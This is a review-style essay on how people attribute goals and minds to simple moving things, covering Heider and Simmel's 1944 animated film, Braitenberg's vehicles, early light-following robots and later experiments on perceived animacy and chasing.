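# Attribution of agency to simple mechanisms: Heider–Simmel animations and Braitenberg vehicles

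## The film, the vehicles and the question they raise

People readily describe things with very simple workings as if they had goals, feelings and personalities. The study of this habit usually starts with two demonstrations. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel published an experiment that used a short animated film of geometrical figures. In 1984 the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg published *Vehicles*, a book of thought experiments about small imaginary machines whose few wires make them move as though they were afraid, angry or in love.

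*An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944) describes a film about two and a half minutes long. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move about near a rectangle, one section of which opens and closes like a door. Partway through, the large triangle moves into the rectangle, where the disc already is, and the door closes. Several times, the large triangle moves suddenly towards the disc, and the disc moves to another corner before the triangle reaches it. Meanwhile, the small triangle moves along the outside of the rectangle to the door. The door opens, the disc comes out, and the door closes again with the large triangle still inside. This description is rather hard to follow, and it is much easier to say that a bully has cornered someone, a friend lets her out, and the two of them lock him in. Heider and Simmel asked 34 viewers simply to write down what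 happened, and all but one described living beings.

Braitenberg's vehicle 2b has two light sensors in front and two motors behind, one for each rear wheel. Each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side, which turns faster when the sensor receives more light. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor receives more light than the right one, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle turns towards the lamp. As it gets closer, both sensors receive more light and both wheels speed up, so it hits the lamp at high speed. Notes from the University of Sussex quote Braitenberg as saying, "Vehicle 2b is AGGRESSIVE, obviously."

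Braitenberg was teasing the reader. Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007), a student exercise based on the book, quotes his warning that we will be tempted to use psychological language about the vehicles even though "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put there ourselves". The vehicles are imaginary, but Shalizi's 1997 review of the book, *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, points out that anyone could build them. People had already built very similar machines in the 1940s and 1950s.

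When a viewer describes something in mental terms, what can we learn from the description about the thing itself? We might learn a good deal, since people constantly describe one another this way and are often right. But we might learn only about the viewer.

Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of a movement lead to which interpretation, much as a student of colour vision asks which conditions make a surface look red. They deliberately set aside whether the interpretations were correct, which had been the main question in earlier research on how people judge one another. Their film would be a poor test of correctness, because nothing inside the triangle moves it. The film-makers shifted cardboard cut-outs a short distance between exposures, and their own list of scenes includes "T chases c within the house", where T is the large triangle and c the disc. A viewer who reports a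 chase has therefore got something right about the film, in the way that a reader gets something right about a novel. A vehicle carries the cause of its movement around with it, and its designer knows every wire, so one can compare a description of the vehicle with its wiring.

Heider (1896–1988) was born in Vienna, took his doctorate at Graz and taught at Smith College in Massachusetts. He later founded attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. Simmel (1923–2010) was born in Jena and reached the United States as a refugee in 1940 with an eighth-grade education. She earned a Harvard doctorate nine years later and went on to teach psychology at Brandeis University. Braitenberg (1926–2011) came from Bolzano in South Tyrol and trained in medicine and psychiatry. He studied the nerve fibres of flies and mice, and for many years was a director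 of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen.

### Terms, and four claims that are easy to confuse

A *mechanism* is the set of parts and rules that actually produce a system's movement or output. Vehicle 2b's mechanism is two sensors, two wires, two motors and the rule that more light means more speed. *Agency* is acting for goals, rather than being pushed or merely reacting. A person who walks downhill to buy bread has agency, unlike a stone that rolls downhill. People disagree about whether a vehicle that steers into a lamp has agency.

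*Attribution* means describing or treating something as having a goal, a feeling, a trait or some other mental state. Heider and Simmel used the word a little more narrowly, borrowing it from research on colour. Grey paper in sunshine and white paper in shade can send the same light to the eye, and the viewer attributes the greyness either to the paper or to the lighting. Likewise, when two shapes move in file, the viewer may attribute the movement to the one in front, which then "leads", or to the one behind, which then "chases". In a footnote, they caution that the word makes the process sound more intellectual than it is, since nobody first notices bare movement and then works out which shape it came from.

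*Perceived animacy* is the visual impression that a moving shape is alive, whatever the viewer believes about it. *Over-attribution* is attributing more mental states, or richer ones, than the mechanism contains. To show over-attribution, one has to know the mechanism, which is easy with a vehicle. One also needs some view about what it would take for a mechanism to contain a mental state, and philosophers disagree about that.

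Someone who says "the big triangle is chasing the disc" could mean, or could lead a listener to infer, any of four things:

1. It looks alive. This is a report of a visual experience. Heider and Simmel wrote that the impression of the two triangles hitting each other is "phenomenally compelling".
2. It is convenient to describe it by goals. Heider and Simmel did so themselves. Their scene list has the triangles fighting and the large one trying to get out of the house, and they explained that they had used a few "anthropomorphic" words because a purely geometrical description would be too complicated and too difficult to understand.
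3. The speaker believes that it has a mind.
4. It has a mind.

The written sentence is the same in every case, which is a serious problem for any experiment that collects descriptions and counts the mental words in them. Heider and Simmel show that a person can make some of these claims without the others. They reported the impression and used the convenient vocabulary, but presumably neither of them believed that a piece of cardboard wanted anything. If the triangle has no mind, only a person who believes that it has one is mistaken. The visual impression occurs whether or not anybody endorses it, and one should judge the vocabulary by whether it helps people follow or predict what happens next.

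None of the first three claims establishes the fourth. Many people before Braitenberg still used machines to try to draw conclusions about minds from behaviour, or to stop others from doing so.

### The electric dog

Jacques Loeb, a physiologist, spent much of his career studying why some animals move towards light. He proposed that when light falls more strongly on one eye, it changes the tension of the muscles on one side of the body, and the animal turns until both eyes receive the same amount. The muscles then pull equally, and the animal goes straight ahead to the light. This explanation did not involve wanting, curiosity or pleasure. Loeb thought the best proof of it would be a machine that behaved in the same way, and by 1915 he could cite one.

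According to *Electric Dog* (2007), the American radio engineers John Hammond Jr. and Benjamin Miessner designed the electric dog in 1912, and Miessner built it. It was a box about three feet long on three wheels, with two large lenses at the front that looked like eyes. Two selenium cells, which conduct electricity better in the light, sat behind the lenses. Light on either cell switched on the driving motor. Light on only one cell also activated an electromagnet that turned the rear wheel and swung the shaded cell into the light. The dog followed a hand-held torch round a room at about three feet per second. Miessner reported that people who did not know how it worked found its performance "very uncanny indeed".

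Loeb concluded that there was no more reason to attribute sensations of brightness or pleasure to lower animals when they turn to the light than to Hammond's machine. He argued that the machine follows light without having a mind, so the fact that an animal follows light is no evidence that it has one.

This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the machine adds less to it than Loeb claimed. He said that his theory had been the basis for the machine's construction, so the machine was almost certain to agree with the theory. It proves that two light cells and a steering magnet are enough for following light, but not that a moth works the same way. Showing that requires experiments on animals, and Loeb had better evidence there. He described Bradley Patten's measurements of blowfly larvae, which crawl away from light. Patten set the larvae crawling between two beams of light from opposite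 sides. When the beams were equal, the larvae went almost exactly straight. When one beam was weaker by a quarter, they veered towards it by about 9 degrees on average, and when it was weaker by half, by about 20. Loeb remarked that a person lost in the dark would walk to one of two lighted houses, not to a point between them that depended on how bright each one was.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

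Two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, undermined that remark. The neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built them in 1948 and 1949 and set them down in front of two equal lamps. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003) includes the notes in which Grey Walter explained what happens. The robot's single photocell rotates with the steering, so light from one lamp reaches it before light from the other. The robot goes to one lamp, veers off when the light becomes too bright, and goes to the other. Grey Walter concluded that being able to choose does not depend on "any mysterious power". A machine with only two valves can go to one house rather than to a point between the two, provided that it scans, so this behaviour is no better a sign of a mind than following a light is.

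Grey Walter's robots, which he called "tortoises", each had one photocell, one touch switch, two valves and two motors. In the dark, the steering motor kept turning the front wheel while the driving motor ran at half speed, so the robot moved in loops. A moderate light on the photocell stopped the steering and raised the driving motor to full speed. Grey Walter had also wired a small lamp to the steering motor to show when it was running. The lamp had an unplanned effect when the robot faced a mirror. Its reflected light reached the photocell, which stopped the steering and turned the lamp off. With no light on the photocell, the steering started again, the lamp came back on, and the cycle repeated. Grey Walter reported that the robot flickered and jigged in front of its own image in a way it did in no other situation.

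His own claims about this were more careful than the versions that later circulated. In 1950 he wrote that a biologist who saw an animal behave like this "would be justified" in crediting it with "a capacity for self-recognition". In his 1953 book *The Living Brain*, in a passage reprinted in *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, he wrote that the same behaviour in an animal "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness". He added that the machine was superior in this respect to many quite "high" animals, which treat their reflection as another animal. Both statements are conditional and concern what an observer could conclude from seeing the dance without knowing the circuit.

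The conditional allows two conclusions. If the dance is good evidence of self-awareness in an animal, then perhaps the robot has a little self-awareness too. Or, since a lamp and a relay are enough to produce the dance, it was never good evidence in the animal. Loeb would have drawn the second conclusion. Grey Walter was less strict. He too argued from machine to animal, since he built the tortoises to test whether complex behaviour might come from rich connections among a few parts rather than from a large number of parts, but he was happy to apply animal terms to the machine. His list of what the model should display included curiosity and "free-will in the sense of unpredictability". Both conclusions assume that similar behaviour has similar causes, or at least deserves similar descriptions, and someone who rejects this assumption can attribute a mind to the animal but not to the robot.

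There is also some doubt about whether the dance took place as described. Grey Walter recorded the robots' paths by fixing a lighted candle to their backs and leaving the camera shutter open. Holland points out that in the surviving mirror photograph the candle is by far the brightest light in view, and that it stays lit when the steering stops. To him, the path looks like that of a robot that approaches the reflected candle, bumps into the mirror, backs off and approaches again. He allows that a real mirror dance may have occurred on other occasions. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* reports a remark, heard on a visit to a Bristol robotics laboratory in 2009, that the replica tortoises there could not reproduce the dance satisfactorily. This evidence is secondhand, but it agrees with Holland's reading. If this reading is right, Grey Walter overstated what the robot did, apart from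 any question of whether it had a mind.

### Simon's ant

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, started from the behaviour and asked what we can infer from it about the mechanism. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he describes an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a small dune at an angle, goes round a pebble, and stops for a moment when it meets another ant. To avoid anthropomorphising about the ant's purposes, Simon draws its path and shows the unlabelled drawing to a friend. It might be the track of a skier on a rocky slope, a boat tacking between islands, or the course of a student's search for a geometry proof.

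The ant's path is irregular and hard to describe. Simon attributes the irregularity to the beach. An ant with a rough sense of where home is and a few rules, such as taking steep slopes at an angle and going around what it cannot climb, will leave a complicated track on complicated ground. He mentions Grey Walter's "turtle" and suggests that an engineer could build a similar machine the size of an ant. An observer who infers a complicated mechanism from the track mistakes the complexity of the ground for complexity in the ant.

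Simon's claim is about complexity, and it leaves the ant's agency largely intact. The ant still has a home and aims to reach it. One can accept everything Simon says about the beach and still describe the ant by its goal, giving up only the elaborate planning that its track seemed to require. Braitenberg's vehicles raise the harder question of whether to give up the goal as well.

Simon then put "man" in place of "ant" and proposed that human beings, too, are quite simple as behaving systems. He presented this as an empirical hypothesis, to be tested by whether a few simple properties account for what people do, and he conceded that ants and people are very complex at the level of cells. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1975) cited the passage as an example of how science knowingly distorts reality and then accepts the distortion as a complete account. That criticism seems unfair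 to Simon's claim about the ant, which was only that the cellular details may be largely irrelevant to its dealings with the world outside. It has more force against his claim about people, because Simon protected that claim by counting a person's memory less as part of the person than as part of the environment. If everything someone has learned counts as environment, it is not very surprising that what remains is simple.

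## The 1944 film: what viewers saw and wrote

Simon's friend had only a line on paper and had to guess what had made it. Heider and Simmel's viewers saw movement, with its pauses and changes of speed, and they saw three figures instead of one. The two psychologists had also put every complication in that movement there by hand, whereas the beach accounted for the complications in the line.

### The film

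Heider and Simmel laid their cardboard figures on a horizontal sheet of translucent glass with a light above it, and a mirror below the glass threw the image into the camera. The work took about six hours, according to a passage from Heider's 1983 autobiography that Gordon and Roemmele quote in *An Authoring Tool for Movies in the Style of Heider and Simmel* (2014). The paper divides the result into twelve scenes and calls the rectangle a house:

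1. The large triangle goes to the house, opens the door, enters and closes it.
2. The small triangle and the disc appear and move about near the door.
3. The large triangle comes out towards the small one.
4. The triangles fight and the large one wins. Meanwhile, the disc goes into the house.
5. The large triangle goes in too and shuts the door.
6. It chases the disc around inside, while the small triangle moves along the outside wall to the door.
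7. The small triangle opens the door, the disc comes out, and the two of them close it.
8. The large triangle seems to try to get out, but does not manage to open the door. Outside, the other two move in circles and touch several times.
9. The large triangle gets the door open and comes out.
10. It chases the other two twice round the house.
11. The small triangle and the disc leave the picture.
12. The large triangle hits the walls of the house until they break.

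The film's length is slightly uncertain. The paper gives about two and a half minutes, but copies on the web run for about 75 seconds. According to the Orphan Film Symposium's blog (2008), even a slow classroom projector would take only 100 seconds to show that footage. Heider and Simmel may have counted both of the showings that each group of viewers saw. If they didn't, some footage is missing from the version most people know today.

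### What the viewers wrote

All 114 viewers were undergraduate women at Smith College. The 34 in the first group simply wrote down what happened. Of these, 33 described living beings, usually people but birds in two cases, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, and she turns up with another man. The men fight, she goes into the room to get out of the way, and the first man follows her in. After the couple escape, he is too angry to open his own door. Another viewer wrote a parody with a villain, a hero and "sweet circle", and apologised for not catching the exact conversation. She was clearly enjoying herself, so her report is poor evidence of what she believed.

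The remaining viewer described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. She wrote about rectangles, openings and circular motion until near the end, where she called the large triangle "he" (Heider and Simmel added "sic!") and said it broke through the sides after "finding no opening". She left out the fight and wrongly said that the disc entered the house after the large triangle. This is only one viewer, but her mistakes suggest that people who do not organise the movements into a fight and an escape may have trouble keeping track of them.

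That gives some support to Heider and Simmel's remark that a purely geometrical description would be too complicated, though the remark is about human readers. Gordon and Roemmele built a web program for making similar films, which stores each film as a list of the positions and rotations of three shapes and a door over time. The list records everything on the screen, but hardly anyone could tell from it what had happened.

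Heider and Simmel gave only the first 34 of their 114 viewers an open instruction to describe the film. They told the other 80 to see persons, so only the first group can show what people do without prompting. Just 56% of that group told a connected story. Popular accounts tend to blur the difference between the groups. Gottschall (2021), in *Our storytelling nature*, writes that 97% of the 114 viewers saw a story after simply being asked to describe the film, but 97% (111 viewers) is the share who described living beings, whether or not they told a story.

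Heider and Simmel told the second group, of 36, to interpret the movements as the actions of persons. After the film, each viewer opened a sealed list of ten questions. The first three were about what kind of person each figure was. Others were about why the triangles fought, why the disc went into the house and why the large triangle broke it. The viewers answered in their own words, and Heider and Simmel sorted the answers into categories of similar meaning. One viewer could appear in several categories.

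| Figure | Description | Viewers (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Large triangle | aggressive, mean, a bully | 35 |
| | strong | 5 |
| | stupid | 3 |
| Small triangle | brave, defiant | 17 |
| | clever, sly | 13 |
| | weak | 6 |
| | protective, loyal | 5 |
| | timidly aggressive, quick to run away | 4 |
| Disc | frightened, meek, dependent | 27 |
| | female | 22 |
| | clever | 5 |
| | courageous | 4 |
| | weak | 3 |

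Half of the viewers explained the fight as two men fighting over a woman. Another 11 thought the large triangle attacked simply because of its character, and one of them described it as a witch trying to catch two children. Three said the triangles fought over the disc, without mentioning romance. Of the remaining four viewers, two said the other two figures had teased the large triangle, one said those figures wanted their house back, and one said the large triangle was a mother whose children had come home late.

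These answers cannot show that people spontaneously see the shapes as persons, because the instructions told viewers to do so. The question "Why did the two triangles fight?", for example, assumes that they fought. The answers do show that viewers agreed about what kind of persons the shapes were. Viewers chose their own adjectives, and 35 of them independently called the large triangle something like a bully. Heider and Simmel thought that this impression came from the way it fights, since it keeps hitting the small triangle after the small one has stopped moving and stands against the wall. They also thought that the large triangle seems strong more because it wins than because it is large.

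Even with these instructions, many answers described little more than the movements. One question asked what the other two figures did while the large triangle was shut in. Twelve viewers wrote that the two figures were happy, kissed or congratulated each other. The rest wrote only that the figures ran around, or that they escaped, which happens later in the film.

A recent replication suggests how much the instruction adds. Marañes, Gutierrez and Serrano (2024), in *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution*, redrew the film and showed it to 27 people on a screen and 26 in a virtual-reality headset. Everyone watched it first without guidance and then again after a suggestion to imagine the shapes as humans. On a scale of social attribution from 0 to 6, the average score rose from 2.2 to 3.5 on the screen and from 2.3 to 4.2 in the headset. Among the screen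 viewers, the share of statements unrelated to social attribution fell from 55% to 26%. Some of the increase in scores may come from seeing the film a second time, since viewers also noticed more of its main events. Still, the unprompted scores are below the middle of the scale, and people who read that "all but one described living beings" probably imagine much richer descriptions than most viewers write on their own.

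The third group, of 44, saw the film backwards and answered only four of the questions: what kind of person each figure was, and what the story was. All but two described human actions, though they no longer agreed on which ones. In one story, Man is in a cell that represents Fate, and Woman arrives with Evil. In another, the large triangle is a prisoner whom the other two fail to kill. In a third, a father and mother argue over a child who will not come out of a room. Heider and Simmel found the answers too varied to tally as they had the others.

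The Orphan Film Symposium noticed that a university teaching site had this result wrong. According to the site, the illusion of humanlikeness disappears when the film runs backwards. The correction is fair, but the 1944 result does not show that the illusion survives reversal without prompting, because this group was also told to see persons. Heider and Simmel refer to the 42 as those "who were able to follow instructions". The result shows at most that people who look for persons in the reversed film can find them. Gottschall watched it backwards without any such instruction and expected to see his love story rewind. Instead, he saw the former bully as a solid citizen under attack from two delinquents. But he is a scholar of storytelling and already knew the film well.

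### Who started it, and why

Heider and Simmel's explanation of how viewers get from moving shapes to a story depends on what they call the *origin* of a movement, the figure that the viewer takes to have started it. They sorted the movements in the film by whether the figures touch and whether they move together or one after the other, which gives four combinations.

Viewers see a blow when two figures touch briefly and move in turn. The large triangle rushes at the small one, touches it and stops, and at that moment the small one starts moving in the same direction. Viewers have a strong impression that energy passes from one to the other, and the figure that moved first looks like the cause. When the film is run backwards, the small triangle moves first, touches the large one and stops, and the large one moves off. Viewers then see the small triangle hit the large one.

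Order also matters when the figures move in turn without touching. In the scene inside the house, the large triangle moves first each time and the disc second. About 95% of the second group described this as a chase or an attack by the triangle. Only four viewers of the reversed film interpreted the scene, but three of them described the disc as trying to catch the triangle, drive it out or keep it in. Heider and Simmel compared this to the fallacy *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, the assumption that whatever came first was the cause.

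When two things move at the same time, viewers cannot use the order of events to tell which one is causing the movement. If a triangle and a door swing together in contact, the triangle could be pushing the door, or the door could equally well be pushing the triangle. Every viewer saw the figures move the door, both in the original film and in the reversed one, where a triangle that had pushed the door shut instead pulled it open. Heider and Simmel's explanation is that the door never moves unless a figure is touching it, while the figures often move on their own. They predicted that if the door had moved by itself elsewhere in the film and the triangle never had, viewers would have seen the door push the triangle. This is a good prediction, but they did not make a film to test it.

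Two figures that move in file without touching are also ambiguous. A dog running behind a rabbit through high grass seems to be chasing it, but a small rabbit running behind a big one seems to be following its lead. When the large triangle circles the house behind the other two figures, almost everybody sees it chasing them, because it has already won a fight and cornered the disc. In the reversed film the large triangle is in front, and nine viewers said clearly whether it was being chased or was leading. Four said the small figures were chasing it, and these viewers had described it as timid, cowardly, cautious or guilty of something. The other five said it was leading them, and two of these thought it was trying to rent or sell them something, probably its house. Heider and Simmel concluded that viewers interpret an ambiguous movement to fit the rest of their story. That seems likely,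 but the viewers wrote their accounts afterwards, so some may have decided first who was chasing whom and then chosen a personality to match.

Viewers usually went further and gave the origin a motive. In scene 4, a disc crosses a line into a rectangle, and nothing in that movement indicates why. Of the 14 viewers in the first group who gave a cause, 11 wrote that the disc was hiding or running for shelter. Two thought the large triangle had pushed it in, and one thought the disc did not want to be with the triangle. In scene 5, the large triangle also enters the rectangle. All nine viewers who gave a cause said it was following or pursuing the disc, although the chase inside the rectangle comes only in the next scene. Later events can therefore change the motives people give for earlier ones, at least when they write after seeing the whole film twice.

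Heider and Simmel argued that motives make a changing scene stable. A passenger looking out of a moving train sees a constantly changing view, and can connect the different views by reference to distant objects. In the film, positions and speeds also keep changing, but "he wants to catch her" remains true while the large triangle enters the house, shuts the door and darts from corner to corner. This single motive connects movements that viewers would otherwise have to remember as separate facts.

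This is an attractive account of why the habit is useful, but it does not explain how people do it. Heider and Simmel said their experiments could not answer that question. They also called their reasons for particular interpretations tentative, since those reasons were based on impressions from watching the film. Finding out which features matter requires changing them separately, as later researchers did.

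### Heider's plan

The 1944 paper does not mention that the film had a plot, which Heider revealed in his autobiography 39 years later. While planning the action, he had thought of the small triangle and the disc as "a pair of lovers or friends" and of the large triangle as "a bully who intruded on them". Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, argue that this changes what the experiment shows. In their view, Heider was telling the viewers a story in a language of moving shapes, and they understood it rather than freely projecting intentions onto the shapes.

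Gordon and Roemmele make a similar argument, even though they mistakenly thought Heider had left no account of what he intended. *Pinocchio*, *Dumbo* and *Bambi* all came out in the few years before the experiment. Someone who had just seen an animated film and had to write down "what happened" would naturally take the instruction to mean the story the animators had in mind.

The answers fit this interpretation quite well. Heider planned one character as a bully, and 35 of 36 viewers in the second group saw somebody aggressive. He planned the other two as belonging together, and all 36 viewers saw them that way. His plan didn't specify whether they were lovers or friends, and viewers disagreed about this. When the film ran backwards, showing a story no one had planned, most of the agreement disappeared.

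Attribution still played a part. The cardboard had no intentions to detect, so Heider could communicate a bully only because some ways of moving look like bullying, both to him and to the students. Malle and Ickes accept this, and find his translation of the story into movement at least as intriguing as the viewers' success in following it. His plan helps explain why so many people saw the same persons, but not why moving shapes can look like persons at all.

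His plan also did not control everything viewers saw. Gottschall has shown the film to many thousands of people in classes and lectures. He saw a love triangle, and was frustrated when students insisted they had seen a family drama or a slapstick comedy. He concludes that viewers create the story. Some viewers clearly depart from the plan, but it is hard to say how often, because the showings were informal and Gottschall gives no counts.

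Gordon and Roemmele tried to test how much of a filmmaker's meaning viewers recover. They had 23 tenth-grade students in Los Angeles make films by dragging the shapes from the 1944 film around on tablets. The students made 43 films and wrote descriptions of 34. In one, an evil box eats Mr. Circle and Mr. Small Triangle before Mr. Big Triangle saves them. Nearly half of the actions and states in the descriptions involved talking or other social interaction, perception or emotion, so even beginners intend much more than physical movement, although the researchers had asked for a storyline. The comparison with viewers' interpretations was less successful, because the students spent most of the time meant for it searching for their classmates' films.

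### Altered films, new films and films without a script

Ratajska, Brown and Chabris (2020), in *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, made 32 new coloured animations and collected written narratives from 66 viewers. According to the review *When shapes are more than shapes* (2023), the animations last only 13 to 23 seconds and include plots that are not about conflict. Viewers again attributed social meaning spontaneously, to a degree similar to that in earlier research with the original film, though the amount varied widely between viewers and between animations. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on Heider and Simmel's particular film. It does not show whether viewers projected social meaning onto the shapes or understood what the film-makers meant to convey, because the new animations, like the original, were designed to depict social plots.

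The 1944 viewers were a narrow sample, and some details of what people see may depend on time and place. An experiment by Greenberg and Strickland found that viewers preferred the small triangle. About fifty years later, viewers in the study by Marañes and colleagues rated the disc as the nicest figure, though the large triangle still came last. Marañes and colleagues suggest that people used to admire the small triangle for defending the disc, and now prefer the disc because it keeps out of fights. That is a guess, and the redrawn film or the different viewers could also explain the change.

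Berry, Kean and colleagues (1992) altered the original film to find out what viewers rely on. In *Effects of disruption of structure and motion on perceptions of social causality*, they used a digital special-effects generator to make three new versions, one disrupting the motion, one disrupting the structure of the figures, and one disrupting both. Each viewer described one of these or the original. The descriptions indicated that people tend to treat the original figures as human because of how the figures move.

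Appearance still affects which story people tell. The Orphan Film Symposium cites an experiment in which Zibetti, Hamilton and Tijus changed only the figures' shapes and sizes and found that viewers told very different stories. This suggests that relative size may matter more than Heider and Simmel thought when they attributed the large triangle's apparent strength mostly to its victory.

Most of these films were designed to make the shapes look as if they were doing something. This can be true even of computer-generated films. Bassili (1976), in *Temporal and spatial contingencies in the perception of social events*, generated his films by program and programmed the first to simulate a chase. Film-makers also cannot reliably prevent people from seeing social behaviour. The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of 'social' animations don't always square with researchers' labels* reports that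 viewers sometimes disagree with psychologists about which of the psychologists' animations are social.

*Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019) describes unscripted 30-second cartoons in which three to nine items moved along paths that a computer generated from a simple set of rules. Ten observers wrote short narratives for each cartoon. New observers then saw a cartoon with a narrative about either that cartoon or a different one with the same items, and rated how well the narrative fitted what they saw. They were much worse at judging the fit when there were more than three items, and the largest drop was between three and four.

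With three items, a story about unscripted movement contained enough information for a stranger to match it to the right cartoon. The cartoons had no plot to recover, but their movement constrained what the writers invented, since freely invented stories would have fitted the wrong cartoons just as well. Because the experimenters asked for narratives, this does not show that people would have produced them unprompted.

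Braitenberg's vehicles are more like these cartoons than like Heider and Simmel's film, since nobody draws the path that vehicle 2b takes to the lamp. The difference is not completely sharp, because Braitenberg chose the wiring and knew roughly what the result would look like, but he did not have to move the vehicle a short distance between exposures.

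## Which motions make a shape look alive

Watching Heider and Simmel's film cannot show which features of a movement matter, because too much happens at once. When the large triangle corners the disc, it is the bigger of the two, it moves first, and it has already won a fight. Any of these might make it look like a pursuer. Later researchers cut the display down to one or a few kinds of shape, usually moved by a program, and changed one feature at a time.

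### Pushed, alive or after something

The impression that a shape is alive is easy to confuse with the impression that one object has made another move, or with the judgement that an object has a goal. The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte, whose main book on the subject appeared in 1946, made displays that help to separate the three.

In Michotte's best-known display, square A moves across to square B and touches it, and B moves off. Viewers very clearly see A push B, as in a collision between billiard balls, but neither square looks alive. According to Parovel's review of the field, *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* (2023), Michotte found that the impression of a push disappears if B waits more than about 140 milliseconds after the contact.

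When B leaves about twice as fast as A arrived, A seems to trigger B's movement rather than push it, and B sometimes looks as if it moves under its own power. Michotte found the effect surprising and even comic. In 1968 Kanizsa and Vicario made B move much faster still and start before A reached it. Their viewers said, without prompting, that B "runs away from the first", and some added "because afraid". Viewers see A as the reason for B's movement even though A has not touched it.

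A shape can look alive without a second object on the screen. Michotte also showed a rectangle that stretched and contracted as it moved, and viewers described an animal crawling, though there was nothing for it to push or seem to want. Conversely, a thermostat doesn't look alive, but anyone can judge that it has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, even without seeing it, from a description of what it does.

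### One dot

Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman (2000) showed viewers a single small shape that crossed an empty field and changed its speed and direction once. They asked viewers to think of it as a particle under a microscope and rate it from 1 (definitely not alive) to 7 (definitely alive). The more it sped up and the more sharply it turned, the more alive it looked. A long, thin shape also looked more alive when it pointed in the direction it was moving.

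The usual explanation is that such movements reveal a hidden source of energy. A stone sliding across a table slows down, and it cannot speed up or turn unless something acts on it. Several other cues collected in Parovel's review fit this account:

- Szego and Rutherford found that a dot moving at constant speed looks more alive when it moves faster, even if the difference in speed is an illusion. They suggested that friction would slow a lifeless object, so one that keeps up its speed must be driving itself.
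- They also found that viewers judge a rising dot to be alive more often than a falling dot with the same speed.
- A disc that moves down and up looks like a bouncing ball if it loses height in the way a ball does. If it plainly gains energy, especially over several bounces, it looks like an animal jumping.

These effects are a matter of degree. Szego's thesis, *An Investigation into the Motion Cues*, reports no identifiable boundary between speeds that make a shape look alive and speeds that don't. It also reports an effect of reading experience. People who read only English judged a dot moving from left to right to be faster and more alive than one moving from right to left at the same speed, while people who also read a right-to-left language did not. Since the English-only readers misjudged the speed too, the dot may have looked more alive to them only because it looked faster.

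Tremoulet and Feldman found a problem with the energy explanation when they added a stationary rectangle to the display. If the rectangle stood exactly where the dot changed course, viewers tended not to see the change as the act of a living thing, whether or not a real collision would have produced the new path. Viewers therefore accepted a roughly plausible physical cause for the swerve without carefully checking the movement against the laws of mechanics. *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality* (2006) extends the result to moving paddles. The dot looked less alive when a paddle seemed to have knocked it off course.

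The 2006 paper argues that seeing something as alive may require crediting it with some minimal mental capacity, because ratings of animacy rose and fell with ratings of intention. That inference may be too strong. A visible collision explains the motion without any inner cause, so it could lower both ratings without either depending on the other.

### How badly a wolf can chase

Experimenters can program one shape to pursue another and vary how closely it follows. Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl (2009) used this to measure how much a pursuer can wander before people stop noticing the chase. Their displays contained a "wolf", a "sheep" and other moving shapes, and viewers had to judge whether one shape was chasing another.

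They varied the *chasing subtlety*, the largest angle by which the wolf's heading may depart from the straight line to the sheep. At 0°, the wolf always heads directly for the sheep. At 90°, it may head up to a right angle from that line, but never backwards. At 180°, it may head in any direction, so it isn't chasing at all.

Viewers could not detect the chase once the subtlety exceeded 30°. If the wolf is equally likely to take any heading within the permitted angle θ on either side of the sheep's direction, it approaches the sheep's current position at an average of sin θ / θ of its full speed, with θ in radians. That is 95% at 30°, 83% at 60° and 64% at 90°. A wolf with a subtlety of 60° would still approach quite efficiently, but viewers in this task would have missed the chase. They must therefore rely on a narrower cue than whether the wolf is getting closer.

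Experiments by Gao and his co-workers in 2009 indicated that the impression of a chase depends on the wolf heading for the sheep, and does not simply increase with the correlation between their paths. To test whether viewers notice only that the wolf turns soon after the sheep does, they devised a control in which the wolf chases an invisible sheep. A visible shape copies the invisible sheep's movements, rotated by 180°, so that it goes down and to the right when the sheep goes up and to the left. The wolf's turns still follow the visible shape's turns, but the wolf isn't heading for anything viewers can see. Varrier, Su and colleagues later adapted this control in *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception* (2026).

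The 30° limit is unlikely to be a fixed property of human vision. Tang, Xu and colleagues point out that a dog on a leash lurches erratically while it chases a cat, yet people can easily see what it is doing. In *Perceiving Animacy through Schematic Intuitive Physics*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with free descriptions and visual search, and found that shapes look animate again when something physical can explain why they stray. The explanation doesn't have to be accurate physics, because a simplified scheme of forces borrowed from linguistics produced stronger impressions than Newton's laws did.

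In the paddle experiment, a crude physical explanation for a swerve made the dot look less alive, whereas the leash makes the chaser look more alive by explaining why it chases badly. In both cases, viewers seem to discount whatever motion the surroundings explain and interpret the rest.

### The wolfpack

Most animals face the thing they are hunting, even while they circle it. Gao, Newman and Scholl found that people are better at escaping a pursuing shape when the shapes are darts, which have a front, than when they are discs. But a dart that chases something usually both points at it and moves towards it. In 2010 Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Scholl published experiments that separated the direction a dart points from the direction it moves.

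In one experiment, darts moved at random, each turning so that its tip kept pointing at a moving disc. The disc's position had no effect on the darts' paths, but to viewers the darts looked like a pack of wolves hunting it. The researchers called this the *wolfpack effect* and also obtained it with discs that had "eyes".

In the control display, every dart was rotated by 90° so that its side faced the disc. A rotated dart takes the same kind of random path and turns just as much to keep its side towards the disc as the original did to keep its tip there. The two displays are equally busy and coordinated, but the rotated darts don't seem to hunt the disc. Viewers correctly see them as drifting randomly, according to an abstract by Benjamin van Buren and Scholl that Bownds (2017) reproduces in *Our spatial memory is driven by perceived animacy of simple shapes*.

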